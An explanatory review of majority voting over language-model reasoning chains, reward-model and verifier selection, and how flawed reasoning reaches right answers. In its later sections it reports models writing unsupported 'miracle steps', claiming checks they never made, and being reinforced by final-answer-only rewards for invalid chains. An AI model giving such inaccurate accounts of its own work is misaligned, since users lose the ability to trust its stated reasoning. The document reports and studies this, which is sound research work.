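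For any given question, a model's chains are close to independent. Across a whole benchmark they are not, because some questions are harder than others, so one wrong chain makes another on the same question more likely to be wrong. Cai and colleagues' statement that chains "are not independent" is therefore mostly a difference in wording. The jury theorem fails on the harder questions because it assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. When jurors lean the wrong way, their majority verdict is wrong even if they vote independently.

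Cai and colleagues describe a pool of sampled chains as a few "basins", each containing the chains that end in the same answer. The vote picks the largest basin. In one of their cases, a wrong answer had 18 votes and the right one had 4. When the vote is wrong, the right answer is often the second most common. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the vote was right on 94.5% of the 1,319 questions, and the right answer was among the two most common on 97.3%, or 36 more questions.

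To see how the basins differ, they had the model restate the question as interpreted in each group of chains. The restatements could differ in which quantity the question asks for, which object a number belongs to, or which unit applies. The egg pool has errors of this sort. Chains 5, 6 and 7 subtract the omelette's eggs but not the cake's, and chains 4 and 10 multiply 2 by 4 instead of adding. A basin can have more than one cause, though, because it is defined only by its final answer. Chains 1 and 3, for example, are in the same basin even though their working has little in common.

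*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) is often used as an example of majority voting failing outright. In this small study, three reasoning models attempted 15 competition problems. Voting corrected no errors and turned one right answer into a wrong one. On one problem, all three models made the same invalid step and answered 196 instead of 756.

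The study is limited evidence about self-consistency. It took a vote across three different models, with one greedy chain each, and didn't test repeated samples from one model. Each model also solved only three or four of the 15 problems. Rathva also calculates that if each vote has a 25% chance of being right and there are two possible answers, a majority of three independent votes would be right about 16% of the time, so voting would probably have failed even if the models' errors had been unrelated. Much of the overlap between errors would also be expected by chance. Two of the models failed on 11 and 12 problems and had 11 failures in common, while two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about nine on average.

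Eight of the 11 errors that Rathva analysed came not from faulty deductions but from responses that had reached their limit of 4,096 tokens, where the extractor had picked up an intermediate number. A longer limit might have fixed some of those. The sample contained only two shared reasoning errors, and the clearest is the problem with the answer 196.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors* offers better evidence, because it holds the model constant. Its main comparison uses two sizes of Qwen3, a model family with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing the model's weights. The paper measures how often two wrong chains for the same question give the same answer. If n chains are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the measure is

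C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over the wrong answers. The egg pool has six wrong chains, of which three say 20, two say 22 and one says 16. So C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0) ÷ (6 × 5), or about 27%.

Turning on thinking mode raised C in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. On MATH-500, C rose from 38% to 51% for the 8B model and from 30% to 49% for the 32B model. C was also higher with thinking in all nine comparisons that had enough data when only questions on which both modes had made at least two errors were counted. This restriction matters because a thinking model makes fewer mistakes and so contributes a different set of questions, which could raise C by itself.

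Wrong answer keys might account for part of the rise. If the key is wrong, a better model gives the true answer more consistently, and the measure counts this as agreement on an error. Restricting the comparison to shared questions wouldn't remove the effect, since both modes would fail on a question with a wrong key. Wrong keys seem unlikely to explain a difference of 10 to 20 points on their own, but ruling that out would require checking them.

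Thinking also reduced the number of questions where shared errors could matter. With thinking off, an average of 37% of questions across the ten comparisons had fewer than half of their eight chains right. With it on, the average was 14%. On MATH-500, this reduction roughly offset the greater similarity of the remaining errors. Voting removed about a quarter of a single chain's errors across the study's eight models, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A better model still benefits from voting in proportion to its remaining errors.

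### What a high vote share shows

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the winning answer's share of the votes. They suggested using this share as a confidence score, so that a low share could warn of an unreliable answer.

The share of chains that give an answer directly estimates the model's probability of giving that answer. If 40 of 50 chains end in 18, then 18 is almost certainly the model's most likely answer, and a vote over another 50 chains would very probably return it again. The share does not show whether 18 is correct, which depends on how often the model assigns high probability to wrong answers on questions of that kind.

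Answers that most samples agree on can still often be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course collected, 50 per question. The rank correlation between the majority answer's vote share and its correctness was positive in every set-up, but only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the highest-agreement group of answers was right 52.5% of the time for a small Qwen model and 28.6% for a small Llama model. The Llama model did better on the questions where its samples agreed least.

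But the 48% figure comes from prompts that didn't ask GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, so it doesn't directly measure voting over reasoning chains. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini answered the GPQA questions under both kinds of prompt. Among its answers with at least 80% agreement, 39% were wrong without step-by-step reasoning and 28% with it. Even 28% is a poor error rate for accepting such answers automatically. These models date from 2025 and were weak on GPQA, so their error rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

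A question's format may matter as much as the model. On four-option questions, chains can agree on a letter for reasons unrelated to the answer it labels. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote picked the same answer across the different orders on only 35% of them. The model also chose option D only about 16% of the time, whatever it contained, when an even spread would give 25%. These effects can't be detected if every chain sees the options in the same order. Shuffling the options between samples would at least turn some of the false agreement into visible disagreement.

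On open-ended mathematics, agreement is harder to reach by accident and more informative. In the Qwen3 comparisons, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* estimated the chance that a right answer has more agreement behind it than a wrong one, where 50% would mean that agreement carries no information. The estimates were between 92% and 96% on MATH-500, and between 81% and 89% on four other benchmarks, two of them multiple-choice. These are good scores for ranking answers by trustworthiness, but they don't show how often an answer with, say, 80% agreement is right. To find that rate, a developer has to measure it on questions with known answers, using the same model, prompt and question format as in deployment. Across Ding's six GPQA set-ups, the error rate for answers with more than 80% agreement ranged from 28% to 50%.

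Different models share some errors too, so agreement between them is only a partial remedy. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Their general preferences among the options would have produced only about five matches. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions. On one, all four models in the comparison chose D, while the key listed B.

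Low agreement is often the more useful signal, since it means another sample could easily have given a different answer. But the winning answer can still be right, as the egg question shows.

A developer can also stop sampling once the answers agree. For this use, agreement only has to identify the most common answer. In Ding's simulation, such a rule needed an average of 19.8 samples per question, compared with 50 for the fixed vote. The two methods were equally accurate, and both returned a wrong answer about 60% of the time.

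## Choosing with scores, verifiers and models that read the candidates

A majority vote uses only the final answer of each chain. Other selection rules also use the working, or the model's confidence in it, so they can return an answer that most chains did not reach. *Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) splits the accuracy of any rule that picks from the pool into two factors: coverage (the chance that the pool contains a right answer) and the chance that the rule picks a right answer when there is one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, the majority vote picked a right answer in about 89% of the cases where the pool contained one, and a perfect selection rule would have raised accuracy by 9 percentage points.

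An imperfect rule can also lower accuracy by replacing correct votes with wrong answers. The same paper calls a change from wrong to right a *rescue* and a change from right to wrong a *regression*. The gain in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of questions.

### Best-of-N

If a developer has a scorer that rates whole solutions, the simplest rule is to return

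the chain y with the largest value of r(x, y)

where x is the question, r is the score and y ranges over the N chains in the pool. This rule is called *best-of-N*. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, treat the majority vote as a special case, in which a chain's score is the share of the pool that has its answer.

The usual scorer is an *outcome reward model*, a language model trained to rate a whole solution by how likely its answer is to be right. It reads the question and one chain at a time. Suppose it gives the ten egg chains these scores:

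| Final answer | Scores | Highest | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.8 and 0.3 (chains 1 and 2, valid); 0.9 and 0.4 (chains 3 and 4, invalid) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.95, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.95 | 1.85 | 0.62 |
| 22 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Best-of-10 returns 20, because a chain that left out the cake has the top score. The scorer is still better than chance. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong chain, it scores the right one higher in two-thirds of them, counting ties as half. But best-of-N returns only the top-scoring chain, so one overrated wrong chain is enough to make it fail.

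A *process reward model* reads the same chain but rates each step. Developers commonly reduce the step scores to one number by taking the lowest score, the product of all the scores, or the score of the last step. If such a model gave chain 3 a score of 0.1 for "4 × 6 = 22" and 0.9 for "22 − 4 = 18", the chain would get 0.1, 0.09 or 0.9 respectively. The product also penalises longer chains, since three steps at 0.95 each give 0.86 and ten give 0.60. Chains 5, 6 and 7 leave out the cake, but every line in them is correct arithmetic, so a scorer that mostly checks one line at a time may rate them as highly as chain 1.

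Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, compared best-of-8 with voting on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each. They sampled 128 chains per problem, divided them into 16 pools of eight, and scored the chains with two outcome reward models from the AceMath family. The table gives percent accuracy on two of the contests, AIME 2024 and HMMT 2025, using the larger reward model (72 billion parameters). The weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer.

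| Source of the chains | Contest | One chain | Vote | Best-of-8 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | AIME | 50.9 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| | HMMT | 22.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | AIME | 74.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 |
| | HMMT | 46.0 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not thinking | AIME | 11.8 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| | HMMT | 3.4 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 8.1 |

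Across all four contests and both scorers, best-of-8 lost to the vote in 15 of 16 comparisons on thinking-mode chains and beat it in 7 of 8 on the other chains. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learned scorers help more when the chains are weak or noisy. The AceMath models are also older than Qwen3, so they may score a thinking model's writing poorly. A scorer many times larger than the model it rates can therefore do worse than the vote.

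A scorer can also do well on one subject and badly on another. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reanalysed public samples from Llama 3.1 70B that came with scores from Weaver, a system that combines many weak scorers. Choosing the chain with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when LLM judges (language models prompted to grade a response) made the selection. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver score gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge.

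### Weighting the votes

Adding up the scores for each answer protects against a single overrated chain. The rule returns

the answer a with the largest value of Σ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

where wᵢ is the weight of chain i. If every weight is 1, this is the plain vote. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the version that uses a verifier's scores, such as those from a process reward model, as the weights. With the outcome scores above, 18 wins the egg question by 2.4 to 1.85.

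Weighted voting returns only an answer. If the system also shows users its working, the developer has to choose which of the four chains that reach 18 to display. The obvious choice is the one with the highest score, chain 3. The user would get the right answer with an explanation that contains the error 4 × 6 = 22 and leaves out the cake.

If the rule averages an answer's scores instead of adding them, the number of votes no longer counts, and 20 beats 18 by 0.62 to 0.60. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) describes a best-of-N that averages this way. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, this best-of-N scored 4 to 7 points below the plain vote for three open models, but beat it by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini.

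Weighted voting can also fail when the reward model gives negative scores, as many do, because each extra vote with a negative weight counts against its answer. This might explain why the weighted vote on the HMMT thinking-mode chains did worse than the plain vote, best-of-8 and even a single chain, although a scorer that is wrong about hard problems could also account for some of the drop.

Some methods need no separate scorer because they get each chain's weight from the model that wrote it. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is right. Self-certainty and DeepConf use the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote. Marina and colleagues describe confidence-informed self-consistency, a 2025 method that gives each chain a weight proportional to exp(cᵢ / T), where cᵢ is the chain's P(True) score. On average,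 this method matches the plain vote's accuracy with over 40% fewer chains.

These signals are weakest on the hard questions where voting most needs improvement. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* measured how often a right chain gets a higher score than a wrong chain for the same question, with chance at 50%. For Ministral 3 14B, the rate for self-certainty was only 32% to 41% on four benchmarks, so wrong chains tended to get higher confidence scores than right ones. DeepConf's score for the end of the chain did better with GPT-OSS-120B, at 57% to 73%.

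Weighting the votes often leaves the result unchanged, even when the weights are informative. If one answer has 60 chains and another has 40, the smaller group needs an average weight more than 1.5 times as high to win. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that, with 128 chains per question, DeepConf-style weights changed the majority vote only marginally. The exception was a version that kept only the most confident 10% of chains, or about 13 per question.

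*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* proposes weighting chains differently, based on whether a chain gives the same answer again. The method keeps the first three-quarters of each chain, has the model rewrite the rest, and counts both answers. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's right chains repeated their answer 66.0% of the time, while its wrong chains did so 22.3% of the time.

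With two possible answers, a chain whose two endings disagree gives equal weight to both, so only the repeated answers affect the outcome. If p is the chance that a single chain is right, the right answer wins in the long run when p × 66.0 exceeds (1 − p) × 22.3, or when p is above about 25%. A plain vote would need p to be above 50%. The science questions had more than two possible answers, so this calculation only illustrates how much the difference in repetition can help. Over 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the method typically reached the plain vote's long-run accuracy with 4.6 times fewer tokens. It still does not check whether the reasoning is valid, because a chain can repeat an answer by repeating a mistake.

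Length is a signal that takes less compute to use. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) uses a chain's length to estimate how likely it is to be right, and weights its vote by that estimate. Wrong chains tend to be longer, perhaps because a common training method penalises a long wrong response less per token than a short one. Related rules let only the shortest few chains vote. Such a rule would work poorly on the egg question, where five of the wrong chains are short because they leave out a subtraction.

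Marina and colleagues train a small ranking model to combine five features of each answer, including its share of the votes, its length in characters and how similar its supporting chains are to one another. In one of their examples, which asks who wrote *Intensity*, 47 of 99 sampled responses gave Stephen King and 42 gave the correct answer, Dean Koontz. With Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects, their ranker with 18 responses beat the plain vote with 99. On MATH-500 it was only competitive with the vote.

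Gains from a learned scorer can come almost entirely from questions where the vote fails. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Among pools that contained both right and wrong chains, the vote picked wrongly 24.7% of the time and the scorer 3.1%. The scorer added nothing when right chains were in the majority. When they were in the minority, it still found the right answer in 92.9% of pools on Countdown, but in only 38.3% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. This difference may be partly because checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a word problem also requires deciding what the question means.

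### A language model that reads the whole pool

A language model with all ten chains in its prompt can detect that two of them disagree about the cake, which a scorer given one chain at a time can't do. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) distinguishes set-ups that use an existing model to read the candidates from those that train one by reinforcement learning. The model can return the number of the best candidate, or it can write a new solution, in which case it isn't limited to the answers in the pool. Without chains 1 to 4, no egg chain ends in 18, but the model could still work out that both subtractions are needed from chain 5, which subtracts only the omelette's eggs, and chain 8, which subtracts only the cake's.

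*Universal self-consistency* asks the model to pick the most consistent of the sampled responses. It suits essays and code, where answers rarely match exactly and an ordinary vote is impossible. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared it with the vote over ten responses on six short-answer benchmarks. Universal self-consistency had an average accuracy of 67.7% against 72.2% for the vote with Llama 3.1 8B, 75.4% against 77.1% with Qwen3-8B, and 82.5% against 82.7% with Llama 3.3 70B.

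The smaller models did worse partly because they are bad at finding the majority. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B picked a response with the most common answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for a random pick and 91.1% for the 70B model. Reading the sampled responses also added 7% to 18% to the running time. For short answers, a developer would do better to count answers, and even for longer ones the benefit was uneven. Compared with a single response, universal self-consistency raised the 8B Llama's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39.9% to 44.2% but slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's.

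In generative selection, a model picks the solution it judges best, even if the others reach a different answer. *GenSelect* (2025) has one model compare summaries of the candidates, after early tests found no significant benefit from showing it the complete chains. Summaries make long chains practical to compare, but they can leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains a small selector on pools of 2 to 16 candidate solutions, of which at least one and at most half are correct. This trains the selector on cases where choosing the most common answer is unreliable. The training includes no pools without a correct solution, and the selector must always choose a candidate.

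Zhao and colleagues trained AggLM, starting from Qwen3-1.7B, to write a new answer after reading a problem and eight attempted solutions. In the prompt, they warn the model that "any, all, or none of these solutions" may be correct, and ask it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. The training reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so AggLM gets full credit for a right answer even if its argument is bad.

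Training worked best on pools where the majority was wrong, mixed with a smaller number where it was right. This mix gave 70.7% on AIME 2024. Keeping all the easy pools gave 66.2%, and training only on pools with a wrong majority gave 64.2%, hardly better than the untrained model's 63.6%.

On thinking-mode chains from Qwen3-1.7B, AggLM beat the vote by 3 to 5 points on all four contests. On chains from Qwen3-8B, it gained about 1 point on each AIME contest, where the vote was already close to 80%, but 4 points on HMMT 2025 and 8 on HMMT 2024. Gains were largest where the leading answer had few votes. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a one-point difference isn't strong evidence, but AggLM beat the vote on every contest with both models' chains.

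The results on non-thinking chains show the risk of comparing a model that reads the candidates only with the vote. On HMMT 2024, AggLM scored 17.0%, although at least one of the eight chains was right only 16.1% of the time, so it must have solved some problems that every chain got wrong. But a single thinking-mode chain from the underlying model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 22.5% on the same contest, and on AIME 2024 it scored 50.9% to AggLM's 30.0%. On both contests, sampling one chain with thinking switched on would have been more accurate than using AggLM to combine non-thinking chains.

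A related project, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), trains the sampler as well as the model that combines the chains. It argues that a sampler whose training doesn't account for the combining step writes many near-duplicate chains. It therefore rewards the sampling stage when at least one of k chains is right, and the combining stage when its one answer is right.

*PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model that reads the candidates recovers 22% to 41% of the correct answers that lost the vote, depending on the model. For example, Gemini 3 Flash recovered 57 of 170 such answers when prompted to reason through the candidates. These rates cover only questions where the vote was wrong, so they can't include regressions, where the model replaces a correct winner with a wrong answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* counts both recoveries and regressions. Its method replaces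 the vote's winner only if at least k of eight further attempts agree on a different answer.

Further attempts seldom changed anything when they were ordinary chains from the same model, and never did with k at 7 or 8. Having the model write programs worked better, producing 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases with k at 5, and 2.59 rescues and no regressions with k at 6. Chains from a more accurate second model produced as many as 9 rescues per 100. But combining the smallest model's 16 responses with eight from either of two stronger models scored lower than a vote over the stronger model's eight responses alone.

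Some right answers lose because of their format. Ma and colleagues show eight candidates for a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Three candidates had no readable answer, three gave A, one gave F and one gave the correct answer, J, so the vote returned A. They wrote a program that completes unfinished candidates and puts answers in the expected form before selection. On GPQA Diamond, it raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. Even the higher figure is below the 25% expected from guessing, so most of the gain probably came from repairing unusable responses rather than from better selection.

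### When wrong solutions pass the check

For code, a developer can run tests on each candidate and keep sampling until one passes. If every passing program were correct, accuracy would keep rising with coverage, but wrong programs can pass weak tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to accept or reject programs, then checked the accepted ones with the much larger HumanEval+ test suite. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also converted decimals to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers.

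Stroebl and colleagues call such programs false positives. The term means something different when applied to chains 3 and 4, whose final answers are right. More sampling can't make a passing program more trustworthy. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, its accuracy can't exceed 80% however many it writes, and a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on the first attempt will always beat it. For several of the models they tested, this limit was below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

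Iyengar derives a formula for this limit. Let p be the chance that a chain is right, τ the chance that a right chain passes, and f the chance that a wrong chain passes. A single chain passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system returns a random passing chain, the chance that it returns a right one is

(τp ÷ s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of passing chains that are right. The second is the chance that at least one of N chains passes, and it is the only one that grows with N.

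If chains in the egg pool pass when they score at least 0.5, two of the four right chains and two of the six wrong ones pass. So p is 0.4, τ is 1/2, f is 1/3 and s is 0.4, and the limit is 50%. The table compares this rule with best-of-N for fresh pools where each chain is equally likely to be any of the original ten.

| Chains | At least one right | Random passing chain is right | Top-scored chain is right |
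|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 39% | 49% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 32% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.5% |

Best-of-N improves at first and then collapses, because the chain that scores 0.95 is wrong and a larger pool is more likely to contain a copy of it. In practice, this depends on whether the highest scores go to right or wrong chains, and you can't tell which from the scorer's average accuracy. Even the 50% overstates the system's performance, since half of the right chains that pass are copies of chain 3.

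The passing rule's success rate never falls as N grows, but its wrong answers increase too. With one chain, it returns a wrong answer 20% of the time and nothing 60% of the time. With ten, it returns a wrong answer half the time. Stroebl and colleagues accounted for this by giving 1 point for a correct program, 0 for returning no program, and a penalty for an incorrect program that passes. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even when sampling was treated as free. The models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgement. Some tasks are vague about unusual inputs, so a few "wrong" programs may be reasonable readings of the task.

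Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase, and accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

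Stroebl and colleagues concluded that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often. Both are right, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval's tests, the share of wrong programs that passed rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 1,000 programs include 100 right ones and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of the passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 1,000 programs include 900 right ones and 31 wrong ones that pass, so 3% of the passing programs are wrong.

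With reward models, part of the effect comes from using the same pass mark for both Llama 3.1 models. Wrong answers from the 70B model passed more often than those from the 8B model under 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the 70B model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19. A developer who changes the model that writes the chains therefore has to reset the pass mark.

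A check can also lower accuracy by rejecting right answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, one agent succeeded on 32.5% of single attempts. When an LLM judge had to approve each attempt first, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to use when the judge wrongly rejected one.

When candidates can be checked well, accuracy is limited by what the model can produce. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) describes a system for solving puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule connecting them. The system writes programs and ranks them by how well they reproduce the example pairs. This ranking achieved about 95% of what perfect selection from the same candidates would have, so Moghe and Chin worked on generating better candidates instead.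 Letting the system look for new patterns when its programs failed on the examples raised the share of puzzles solved within two submissions from 57.5% to 67.3%.

Iyengar's method for choosing between more chains and more checking starts with a small pilot on questions with known answers, which gives estimates of p, τ, f and how much the errors overlap. The formula then uses these estimates to predict which set-up will do best within a given budget. On new questions from the same benchmarks, the best version of the method came within a point of the set-up that turned out to be best. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model or always adding judges, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

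## How wrong reasoning reaches a right answer

Chain 3 in the egg pool reaches 18 through two errors that cancel, and chain 4 calculates 16 but gives 18. Real solutions go wrong in both ways and in several others. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 680 solutions that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to 170 competition problems. The model had been trained with rewards only for right final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a first list of error types, and four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked the solutions and revised the list.

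| Type | What goes wrong | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | an operation without a check that it is allowed | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | an unsound method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | a general rule drawn from a few cases | 21 |
| Miracle steps | a sudden right result that nothing earlier supports | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | an unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
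| Outcome irrelevance | an error that does not change the final answer | 15 |

The counts add up to 131, but one solution can contain several types.

Outcome irrelevance includes errors that cancel, as in chain 3, and errors that don't affect the quantity asked for. A solver who finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 still gets the right answer if the question asks for |x|. An error can also leave a remainder, a last digit or a rounded figure unchanged.

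Arcuschin and colleagues give an example of a rule drawn from too few cases. The problem, from an American university mathematics competition called the Putnam, is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the chain contains no such examination.

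An unproved assumption can also lead to the right answer. If a question asks for the largest area a triangle can have under some condition, a solver may assume that the triangle is equilateral, which is often true. Ignoring a precondition can have the same result. Dividing x² = 2x by x without checking that x is not zero gives x = 2 and loses the solution x = 0, but the answer is still right if the question asks for the largest solution.

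A contest's answer format can make a wrong solution produce the right answer. The AIME, an American contest, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a question about a probability may ask for the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that got 9/20 where the right probability was 7/22. Both sums are 29. In another case, a process moved a point in three stages, and the question gave the point's position after six rounds and asked where it had started. The model counted each stage as a full round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. Its answer was still right because every two rounds of this process return a point to where it was.

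A model can easily reach the right answer by luck when that answer is a small number. *Beyond Correctness* gives a model's solution to a puzzle about finding one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model first weighed the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. The heavier pair would be expected to sink whether or not it contained the counterfeit, so the model's later deductions had no basis, but its final answer of two weighings was correct.

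In a miracle step, the answer no longer depends on the working. One solution set up a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73. Chain 4 does the same on a smaller scale.

These types are not equally serious. Neglected preconditions, unverified assumptions and overgeneralization make up 73 of the 131 cases. In these, the reasoning often relies on something true without proving it. Yeadon and colleagues tolerate such gaps and would probably have passed many of these cases.

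### Where a sudden right answer comes from

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could reach some answers without any working. To test this, they had it give only a final answer and collected its 64 most probable answers with beam search, a method that extends several likely texts in parallel. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

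They argue that the model had probably seen some of these problems in training and could recall the answer but not the derivation. The problems were not easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones in a single attempt, even when it wrote out its working. Blind guessing doesn't explain the result either. On AIME, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time. On OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or functions and so are harder to guess, the model did about as well as on the other benchmarks.

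This is reasonable evidence that the answer was available without the written steps, but weaker evidence that the model remembered it. Mang and colleagues call the link "correlational rather than causal", and one of their examples suggests informed guessing. The problem asks how many starting positions, out of 2024, let the second player win a token game, and the answer is 809. The model's guesses included 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518 and 404, which are within 1 of a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter, three quarters and a fifth of 2024. The right answer is close to two fifths, and the model also guessed 807, 808 and 810, which it would not need to do if it had memorised 809. The gap between 83% and 63% may also rest on few cases. It amounts to about four if the probe used only the 21 miracle steps in the table.

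Arcuschin and colleagues also found illogical shortcuts on the 2024 Putnam, which the models can't have memorised because it came out after their training data ended. Manual review confirmed 14 of 17 suspected shortcuts. When they sampled new solutions to questions that had already produced a confirmed shortcut, the shortcut rate was 65%, against 18.8% overall. So some questions seem especially likely to lead to a shortcut, and a large pool of chains for such a question will probably contain it many times.

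Larger models can make these errors too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. They gave each question once to four leading models of 2025 and had people check the solutions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

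These are not general error rates, because the selection favours questions that have a shortcut to the right answer. o4-mini's count may also be higher because its very terse solutions left out steps. Many of the faults were again gaps in rigour. On a question about two rectangles with four corners on one line, all the models overlooked that the corners could come in different orders. GPT-5 simplified another equation without considering that a denominator might be zero.

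### What a reward for the final answer reinforces

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes a group of chains for each question, and a program gives each chain 1 point if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The *advantage* of a chain is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

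Training then makes chains with a positive advantage more probable and chains with a negative advantage less probable. If the ten egg chains form a group, the average reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Chains 1 to 4 each get an advantage of 1.22, and the other six each get −0.82. The update therefore reinforces "4 × 6 = 22" in chain 3 as strongly as "4 × 6 = 24" in chain 1.

*Beyond Correctness* expresses the problem in a short formula. Let α be the chance that the model reasons validly and ε the chance that an invalid chain still reaches the right answer. If valid chains are always right, the expected reward is

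α + ε(1 − α)

For the egg question, α is 0.2 and ε is 0.25, which gives an accuracy of 40%. Training can raise accuracy by increasing α, which is what the developer wants, or by increasing ε. If the share of invalid chains ending in 18 rose from a quarter to a half, accuracy would rise to 60% with no increase in valid chains.

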